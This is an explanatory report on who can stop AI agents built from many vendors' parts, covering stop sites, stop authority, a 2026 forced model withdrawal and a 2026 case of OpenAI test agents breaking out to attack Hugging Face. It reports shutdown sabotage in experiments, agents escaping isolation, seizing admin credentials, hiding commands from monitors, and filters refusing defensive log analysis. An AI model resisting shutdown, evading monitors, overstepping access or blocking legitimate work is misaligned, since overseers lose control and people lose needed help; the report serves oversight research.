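# Who can halt AI agents built by many different vendors in an emergency

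## What has to be stopped when an AI agent is stopped?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through software tools with little human involvement. While a chatbot returns text for a person to act on, an agent files the expense claim, edits the code or places the order itself. Most agent products combine a model from one firm with software from another, and often run on servers that belong to a third. Each firm can switch off its own part, but the agent may keep running because the remaining parts may finish work already under way or switch to a substitute. When an emergency involves agents from many vendors, there are many more parts to switch off.

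Public debate tends to picture an emergency stop for AI as the kind used in heavy industry. For *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall asked several researchers about the idea. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described the factory version as "one big switch" for all the machines, and the AI version as more aspiration than reality. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, thought a local cut-off was "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but a global one was "an almost impossible thing to do". The local case assumes that one person knows where the system runs and can reach the cable.

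### The parts, and who controls them

Take a purchasing agent at a company that makes pumps. Its job is to keep bearings in stock.

An AI agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. A model provider trained the model and usually runs it on servers outside the pump company's control. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their files and run them without the provider. The agent program, known to engineers as the harness, is ordinary software that calls the model and carries out what it asks for. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) divides a working agent into eight layers, one of which is the model. The other seven cover such things as permission rules, step limits, channels for interrupting the agent, and fallback, which switches the program to another model or server when one becomes unavailable. The pump company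 is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. It sets most of these options, though a software vendor may have written the program and may also host it.

The agent also needs tools: the stock database, email and the supplier's ordering system. A small piece of software called a connector links the program to each tool. To get in, the program uses a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that lets an agent use an account or service. The pump company owns the stock database, but the supplier owns the ordering system and can close the account on its side. Infrastructure operators are the firms that run the servers, chips, network and power that all of this depends on.

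On large jobs, an agent can start or instruct other agents, called sub-agents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes them as additional copies of the company's model, Claude, working in parallel on different parts of a task. A purchasing agent might start one sub-agent to compare prices and another to check delivery dates. The permissions that a manager gave the purchasing agent then pass down to its sub-agents in a sequence known as a delegation chain.

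Which firms control which parts of an agent varies considerably by product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents. OpenAI controls both the model and the program of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, a maker of business software, runs the program behind its Breeze agents but relies on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to customers. No company in the index has much control over the outside tools. Control of the models is concentrated. Nearly all of the 30 agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so three providers could in principle stop a large share of them. However, nine of the 30 let customers choose among providers, so those customers could switch if one provider shut off its models.

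### Why a halt does not need the model's cooperation

Suppose the bearings run low. The agent program sends the model the stock figures and a list of available tools, including one that places orders. The model returns a few lines of structured text that name the ordering tool and the supplier and give the quantity as 400 bearings. No order has been placed yet. The program reads the text, checks it against the deployer's permission rules, logs in to the supplier's system with a stored credential and submits the order. It then passes the supplier's confirmation to the model, which produces either another request or a final answer.

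This division of labour holds across vendors. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes a five-step exchange in which the application runs the code. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states the same rule: "The model never runs anything on its own." However, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and one request can set off several searches before the customer's program receives anything. For those tools, the model provider also operates part of the agent program, so a customer that shuts down its own server may not stop a search in progress.

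Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that a model may generate text that resists its own shutdown, but the text has no effect until a program executes it. Because that program is conventional software, revoking its credential, closing its account or cutting its connection will stop it in an emergency, whatever the model generates.

Telling a model to stop does not reliably work. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. When the researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, which takes priority over a user's message, most models became more likely to resist. The situations were contrived, and Perez treats the results as evidence that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common.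 In a benchmark of ordinary, benign scenarios, the rate of shutdown resistance was roughly 16%.

Sabotage succeeded in those experiments because a program carried out the model's commands. A halt can therefore work without the model's cooperation only if the agent's tools and credentials cannot reach the stop control. An agent with administrator rights over the server it runs on can reach a stop command stored there, so its deployer should not count on that command.

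### The six stop sites

A stop site is a point in a running agent system where someone can apply a halt. Perez identifies six. The order in the table is not a recommended sequence.

| Stop site | What a halt achieves | What continues | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No further output | The program may still carry out instructions already issued | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses access to a tool | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route | Deployer |
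| The program's server | The agent program stops | The model still serves everyone else, and someone can start the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model answers no requests | The program runs on, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The chips | Whoever needs the processors cannot get them | Chips already in use: export controls govern acquisition, not operation | Chip maker or regulator |
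| The power supply | The equipment goes dark | Effects on other systems remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs | Utility or data centre |

The sites differ in precision as much as in strength. A halt at the tool interface can be very narrow. The pump company could revoke the agent's credential for the supplier's ordering system and still let it report on stock, although how quickly the revocation takes effect depends on the kind of credential. Cutting off chips or power is the least precise option, because it also takes down every other customer on the same equipment. The same provider usually controls both the model and its servers, but one way to distinguish these two sites is by how many customers a halt affects. The provider might stop the model from generating output for a single account, or it might take the servers out of service for everybody.

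The right-hand column changes if the pump company runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The company then controls the model, the program and both sets of servers, so there is no outside provider to contact.

Sub-agents complicate every row of the table. Shutting down the server that hosts the first agent does not stop a sub-agent on another machine, which may have its own credentials. Perez also acknowledges that the list of six is incomplete. In July 2026, a large group of agents being tested at OpenAI exchanged messages through a shared repository of software components, and that channel was another place where someone could have interrupted them. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, whom Hall also interviewed, prefers to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" rather than a switch. The table supports his view, since every row has an entry under "what continues".

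### What no halt undoes

Some of an agent's effects lie outside the agent. Perez lists messages sent, orders and payments placed, calendar and database entries, and records changed. Interrupting the agent at any of the six sites does not reverse these effects. It also does not stop work the agent has queued in someone else's system, such as a payment scheduled for Friday.

How much this matters depends on how fast the action happens and how hard it is to reverse. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and reversing the trades afterwards is slow, expensive and incomplete. In another, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants stay down after the agent is halted, and capacity takes days to return. Perez suggests delaying the irreversible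 step, for instance by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping a deleted file recoverable, so that a stop can still prevent it. He would delay only actions harmful enough to justify it, since delay can also be dangerous.

How an agent is stopped also affects what it leaves behind. An immediate stop cuts the agent off at whatever point it has reached, while an orderly stop lets it finish or cancel the current step, close what it has opened and save a record. Chemical plants need an orderly stop because abruptly cutting off a reaction can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. The hazard is milder for software. If the pump company shuts off the server after the supplier has accepted an order but before the program has recorded it, the program may order the same bearings again on restart. Liu warns that interrupting a step and then retrying it can silently corrupt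 the operator's data, and recommends tools that can repeat an action without duplicating its effect.

The right kind of stop depends on the situation. An orderly stop gives the agent a little more time to act and relies on the agent program to behave properly while it winds down. If an attacker controls that program, or if every second brings another irreversible payment, the immediate stop is probably the better choice, even if it results in duplicate bearings.

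### Being able to stop an agent and being allowed to

Stop capacity is the technical ability to halt something at a stop site. Stop authority is the legal or contractual right to order or carry out the halt. In an emergency, anyone near an escalator has both, because they can reach the red button and are allowed to press it. With agents, a party often has one without the other. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system, who can see the danger but can do nothing about it. A cloud company is in roughly the opposite position. It can shut down a customer's server in moments, but it may not know what the agent on it is doing, and its contract may not permit the shutdown.

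The authority to stop an agent and the technical means to do it need not belong to the same party. A regulator with no access to any server can order the firm that runs one to stop the agent, provided that the law gives the regulator that power and the firm has kept a working control. Perez's coding of recorded AI incidents suggests that either the authority or the means can be missing. Among incidents where a stop was possible but absent, those involving informational, economic or societal harms mostly lacked someone with clear authority to intervene, while those involving physical harms or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means.

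Even the simplest capacity, a way for the user to stop the agent, is not universal. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a pause or stop for 20 of the 30 agents they studied. They found none for four others, Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, although all four run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. These findings rest on public documents as of the end of 2025, and the researchers did not test the products, so an undocumented stop may exist, though an operator would still have to find it in an emergency.

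### An invented emergency

In a hypothetical case, ten thousand companies each run a purchasing agent that reads stock levels through the same connector. Each company runs its own copy of the connector, so there is no central server to switch off. An attacker inserts altered code into an update. The connector begins to report empty shelves, the models respond to the false figures by requesting more stock, and the agent programs place the orders. Nothing is wrong with the models, and each order is too small to require human approval.

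Liu lists connectors and plug-ins among the supply-chain risks of agent software, and separately warns of attacks in which untrusted content enters an agent's working context. Many agents also share a way of connecting to tools and data. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for these connections.

The 10,000 agents fall into three groups:

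| Agents | Where the model runs | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | On servers operated by two US vendors | The two vendors |
| 2,500 | On servers operated by vendors abroad | The foreign vendors |
| 1,500 | On the owners' own machines, as open-weight models | Each owner |

The proportions are an assumption. They give more weight to foreign and open-weight models than the index does, but the index covers prominent public products and leaves out what companies build for themselves.

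If both US vendors stopped serving the affected accounts, 6,000 agents would lose access to their models, though some might switch to a fallback model. The other 4,000 agents would keep ordering. Each deployer could stop its own agent by removing the connector, revoking the credential for the ordering system or shutting down the program, but it would first have to learn that the shelves were not really empty. Orders already placed would remain in the suppliers' systems, and some of the goods would already be on their way.

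## Who has stopped AI systems so far, and how?

The two best-documented attempts to stop advanced AI systems quickly both happened in the summer of 2026. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, fought off a swarm of agents that turned out to be OpenAI's. Both cases were easier than the hypothetical connector attack because each involved only one firm's models.

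### The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Nolan (2026) lists fears of unauthorised Chinese access among the administration's other reported motives.

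The government and Anthropic describe the early part of Friday 12 June differently. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The models were still running when that deadline passed. Anthropic received a written directive at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., about four and a half hours later.

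The directive ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening. Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department, without a dedicated US power to stop AI systems, had used national-security export controls. Export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country as an export, which is why the order was based on nationality. The directive did not tell Anthropic to switch the models off, but it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans.

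The two sides also disagreed about whether the Amazon finding justified any of this. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. When the company later tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially end new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

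In public, the administration complained more about Anthropic's conduct. Officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had not taken the matter seriously. Outsiders cannot settle the technical question because the directive is unpublished and, as Perez notes, the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Nearly all the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor. In Anthropic's favour, researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

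The restart was slower and came in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it no longer needed an export licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, though Anthropic could only promise customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to restore access as quickly as possible. The company also committed to giving the government earlier access to future models, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

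The directive was effective at withdrawing a model. One company controlled both the safeguards and the access, so one letter was enough to remove Fable 5 from what Anthropic estimated were hundreds of millions of people. Nobody in June was trying to halt an agent that was already doing damage, and the directive would have been much less effective at that because Anthropic's other models stayed available. If the pump company's purchasing agent had been running on Fable 5, it would have lost its model on Friday night, but the company could have switched it to Opus 4.8 a few minutes later.

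### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw, to test how well its models could hack. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got round both restrictions. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the automated scorer of their test worked.

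The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that there is no need to stop it. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovers that agents have gained administrator control of an internal service. It takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
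| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model is behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. |
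| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved. |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its monitoring system uses language models to sort security signals from background noise, and a correlation between several signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had closed the flaws the intruders used, removed the intruders from the affected servers, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. It could do this without knowing whose agents they were. The owner of a system under attack can shut out an agent the same way it would shut out a human intruder.

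To reconstruct what had happened, Hugging Face's responders wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face ended up using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A government that switched off hosted models in an emergency might leave defenders with the same problem. This happened on a small scale in June, when organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence lost access to it.

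Hugging Face may not have been solely responsible for ending the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own report, lists 7,677 reconstructed actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of two batches of agents, started at different times, all cut off early on 12 July. They could not find out why, so part of the slowdown may have had nothing to do with anyone's decision to stop the attack.

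Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its own systems but could not stop the agents themselves, which ran on OpenAI's servers. Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were behind the break-in, so Hugging Face did not know to ask OpenAI to stop them. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and its investigation had found an OpenAI server name and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that this was how OpenAI learned that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Attribution came four days after the public disclosure and nine days after the first confirmed break-in. The public learned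 of OpenAI's role one day later, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### The stops OpenAI did not make, or did not finish

Unlike Hugging Face, OpenAI had the authority and technical ability to stop its agents from the beginning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several chances to do so. In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent exchanging messages with others and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The alert of 27 June led to an investigation that correctly identified the test, but the run continued.

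The action of 5 July stopped the agents, but only for two days. OpenAI revoked credentials, rebuilt the affected service and blocked the weaknesses it had found, but these repairs did not end the behaviour that had broken the service. After OpenAI restarted the tests, the agents found another way out within about a day. The company writes that its incident-response leaders did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered.

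Even the final shutdown was slow, although OpenAI controlled every server, model and program involved in the tests. Responders began stopping the test runs five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. Early the next day they also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the model had created, close six workloads that agents had launched, and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used to pass messages. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all workloads involving the research models. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which it had identified only after the rest.

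On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found digital keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Ending the earlier runs had not disabled the keys.

This account of the response comes only from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues focused on 7 to 13 July, and their terms of reference excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but they say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

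### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what happens when its responders are unsure whether to stop a test. On 27 June the tests continued because nobody had established a need to stop them. Under the new procedure, an automated monitor checks an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get round security controls. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting a concern, and the most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot then conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. They can also end the experiment sooner.

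The two half-hours could add up to an hour before anything pauses. On 11 July, agents extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC, and by 05:04 they had posted live credentials where other agents could pick them up. That evening and overnight, they took under 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrative control over several groups of servers. A pause after an hour would have come too late to stop the first theft but would probably have prevented most of what followed. OpenAI gives a more favourable estimate, that its present monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate after learning exactly what to look for.

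Parts of the procedure did not yet exist when OpenAI described it in August. The company was still developing tools to find and halt tests across all its systems by type of workload, agent or task, and a mechanism to end a test automatically if the people paged did not respond. It also planned to decide in advance who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes OpenAI's eventual goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

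The procedure governs training runs, tests and internal coding work at OpenAI. It would not have helped Hugging Face remove the control software that agents had placed on its servers, which only Hugging Face could do. It also does not stop an agent program that a customer runs on its own server, or affect agents that use another vendor's model or an open-weight one. The pages go to OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI describes no way for an outside victim to demand a pause. Such a channel would have been of little use in July, because the victim did not know whom to call.

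Inside OpenAI, the procedure depends on the monitor detecting something. Axios reports that Anthropic ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past a comparable monitor ten times each. The monitor missed half of them every time and caught only 8 every time, which suggests that detection can fail often. Agents may also interfere with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had at some point disguised one command as another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed altered the logs its monitors ultimately receive. If that holds, the disguise is less worrying, but any such procedure still depends on accurate logs.

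### What happened in 1,213 other incidents

Two events are a small sample. Perez looked for a broader pattern in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. A May 2026 snapshot contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a coding scheme and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Where they disagreed, he applied rules he had fixed before resolving the full set, and he decided the hard cases himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

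Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or about 80%. Perez counts an action as a stop only if it interrupted the deployment before the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall and resumed its patrol as soon as the path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop. The remaining 241 incidents break down as follows.

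| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Only the bottom row resembles what most people mean by a kill switch. The private decisions include Microsoft's removal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its launch, after it began posting racist messages. The agency orders include California's 2021 suspension of a permit to test driverless cars. The June directive would presumably also count as an agency order, even though Anthropic's engineers carried out the shutdown.

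Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. He found no case in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340, somebody had a stop available and did not use it, as was also true of OpenAI on 27 June. In the other 632, a stop could have existed but did not. In 506 of these, nobody had the legal or institutional authority to carry out a stop or compel one, and in 126 the necessary technology had not been built. His main example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Any court could have stopped using it, but no institution existed to review or suspend it, despite years of documented inaccuracy and racial skew.

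For agents the result is reversed. Of the 35 agentic cases where a stop was possible but absent, 30 lacked the technology and 5 lacked the authority. Perez does not test why, but speed is probably a large part of the reason. A fabricated video can stay online for months, and the platform that hosts it can already delete it but has no duty to do so. When a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in 2016, no court or regulator could have intervened in the seconds available. Only equipment in the car could have done so, and cameras that could reliably tell a white trailer from a bright sky did not yet exist.

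That explanation fits cars better than it fits purchasing agents. Perez counts a system as agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, which includes self-driving cars and patrol robots. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked the technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and 6 software agents. Harm from a software agent may also unfold over days, as it did at Hugging Face, which gives a person with authority more time to act. The reversal is a reason to check that a working way to stop agents exists before arguing over who may order it, but six cases are weak evidence about software.

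One of Perez's coding rules may also exaggerate the contrast. He classed harms from deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps because he judged that the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. But it is also not technically feasible to screen such content reliably before publication, and a coder who gave that more weight would class many of these cases as technical gaps.

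Agentic systems were stopped more often (32%) than tools with no agency (18%) or systems that assist a human decision (23%). Perez cannot say whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. He found only two cases in the whole set in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025, the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

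Claude and Codex coded the incidents, and some of the resulting figures are more reliable than others. Before Perez resolved any disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80% of the retained incidents on what stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. After correction for chance agreement, their score on feasibility was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. Perez has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps, because he recorded it only after settling each case. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which they had agreed, deliberately choosing hard ones, and changed 5. The no-stop figure is more robust, because resolving the contested cases the other way would raise it from 80% to about 86%.

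The sample is a larger weakness, because a database of reported harms has few entries for stops that worked. An operator who halts an agent before it hurts anyone has little reason to publicise it. The 80% therefore applies to recorded failures and is weak evidence of how often people stop AI systems in general. Half the incidents date from 2024 or later, and public harms such as deepfakes are more likely to reach the database than an agent's unnoticed error in a company's accounts. The snapshot was taken in May 2026, so it omits the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the attack on Hugging Face.

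## How can anyone tell which agents to stop, and whose they are?

In July, nine days passed between the first confirmed break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A supplier in the connector emergency would have a similar problem. Its staff could see a flood of orders for bearings and refuse them without knowing what sent them. But to get the agents stopped, they would have to reach somebody who controls a stop site.

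Anyone trying to stop an agent first needs to know that software placed the orders, not a buyer at a keyboard. Then they need to find the deployer or the model provider. A deployer may run hundreds of agents, so they also need to know which running copy is at fault and whether it has started sub-agents.

By default, a web server receives little information about which agent is contacting it or who runs that agent. Each request comes from a numerical internet address and includes a user-agent string, a line of text naming the program that sent it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, notes that any program can copy another's user-agent string and that cloud companies share addresses among customers and reassign them over time.

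### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

Websites can look for agents that do not identify themselves. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026, *FP-Agent*) built a site with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, then ran seven browsing agents through it about 1,000 times each and asked 56 students to do the same tasks. Some agents pasted text where a person would type it, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse. A classifier trained on such behavior detected all seven agents, while the commercial bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, detected only one.

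*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that identifies agent products from the timing of requests, connection settings and on-page behaviour. It distinguished six products from one another, from people and from ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy, but was much less reliable early in a visit. Three of the six products ran on the same model, so the classifier was evidently recognising the agent program rather than the model. A supplier could use this method to learn a product's name, but not who had deployed the agent or, for products that work with several models, which provider to call.

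Both teams tested agents on sites they had built themselves, and Wang and colleagues caution that future agents may behave more like people. The method is also less suited to agents that don't use a mouse, such as a purchasing agent that submits orders through a connector, because they leave only network traces.

### An identifier for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one session or job, with a particular user and history. If an attacker hijacks one instance, it can behave very differently from other instances of the same system, so a responder may want to stop only that one.

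The ID contains a unique string and attributes such as documentation of the system, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that the agent started or that started it. The firm hosting the agent would issue the ID and attach it to the agent's requests to outside services. In one scenario, a personal shopping and media assistant malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading other sites. Each site could cancel the assistant's access token, but the assistant could still move on to new sites. With IDs, the host would receive several complaints about the same instance and could shut it down.

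Links between agents' IDs are the most direct way to trace sub-agents to their source. In one scenario, an agent starts sub-agents at several different hosts and tells them to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

An attacker might alter an ID in transit, invent one in a reputable host's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues suggest countering these attacks with encrypted connections, digital signatures, and a cryptographic link between the ID and each output, respectively. But leaving out an ID is much easier than forging one, because a user can pick a host that issues none or run an open-weight model at home. Even if the host cooperates, a user can break the link between two instances by manually copying the first one's inputs into a new session.

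Vendors have so far put more effort into a simpler system, which identifies the service that sent a request and not the individual agent.

### Signed web requests

In the Web Bot Auth system, an agent's vendor creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its own web domain. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the receiving site checks the signature against the public key. No authority issues the keys, and the site needs no earlier relationship with the vendor.

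A valid signature shows only that someone holding a key published at a particular address signed the message, according to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the standard. Someone else may operate the agent, the agent may be harmful, and the request may be unauthorised. A vendor can also abandon an address and set up another. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's identity too, so there may be no model involved.

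An outsider without the private key cannot produce a new signature but may be able to reuse an old one. The minimum signature covers the receiving site's name and the address of the vendor's keys, but not the content of the request. Anyone who obtained a signature could therefore attach it to a different order at the same supplier until it expired, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. Signing the content as well is optional, but suppliers would be wise to require it for orders and payments.

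At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found only one of their 30 agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signing its requests. Several large companies have started since:

- Google signs a subset of its agent's requests. According to Rijo, it calls this experimental and advises sites to keep address checks as their default.
- Amazon signs browser traffic from agents on Bedrock AgentCore, its hosting service for agents.
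- Meta began signing some requests from its personal assistant Muse around 12 October 2026, without an announcement. DataDome, the security firm that noticed, still saw only a relatively small number of signed requests at the end of the month, as Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reported.

Cloudflare checks signatures on requests to the sites behind its network, and Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* describes a similar service. Most web requests still have no signature. Meunier and Major warn sites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, since the request may come from a person, an old script or an honest agent whose vendor has not adopted the system.

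### Registries and description files

A supplier can learn little about a firm from a list of keys on an unfamiliar domain. A draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, therefore defines a "Signature Agent Card", a file in which a vendor states an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. In October 2025 Cloudflare, working with Amazon, published a registry format that lets sites find vendors' keys through curated lists. Cloudflare also keeps its own register, where operators must enter their key directory before it treats their traffic as verified. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a separate category for agents that act for individual users rather than for a single company.

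The vendor writes its own card, so a dishonest vendor can include false information. A curated registry is only as reliable as the curator's checks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

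Honest vendors also leave agents out of their public documentation. At the end of October, Meta's public documentation of its crawlers listed five automated agents but not Muse.

### Identities for software inside a company

Organisations usually identify an agent in the same way as any other running program, which *AI Identity* (2026) calls the dominant response in the standards community. SPIFFE, an existing standard for naming software, gives each program a certificate or token with a name that combines the organisation's "trust domain" and a path. At the pump company, the path might be "purchasing/bearings", so the stock database could distinguish the bearings agent from the payroll agent. A newer kind of credential also names the person or organisation that owns the agent, so that auditors can trace an action back to a human.

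An outside supplier has no particular reason to trust a certificate that the pump company issued to itself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, describes a similar problem with permissions. It concludes that existing standards work well for agents inside one trust domain but may fall short when agents cross into another or act with high autonomy.

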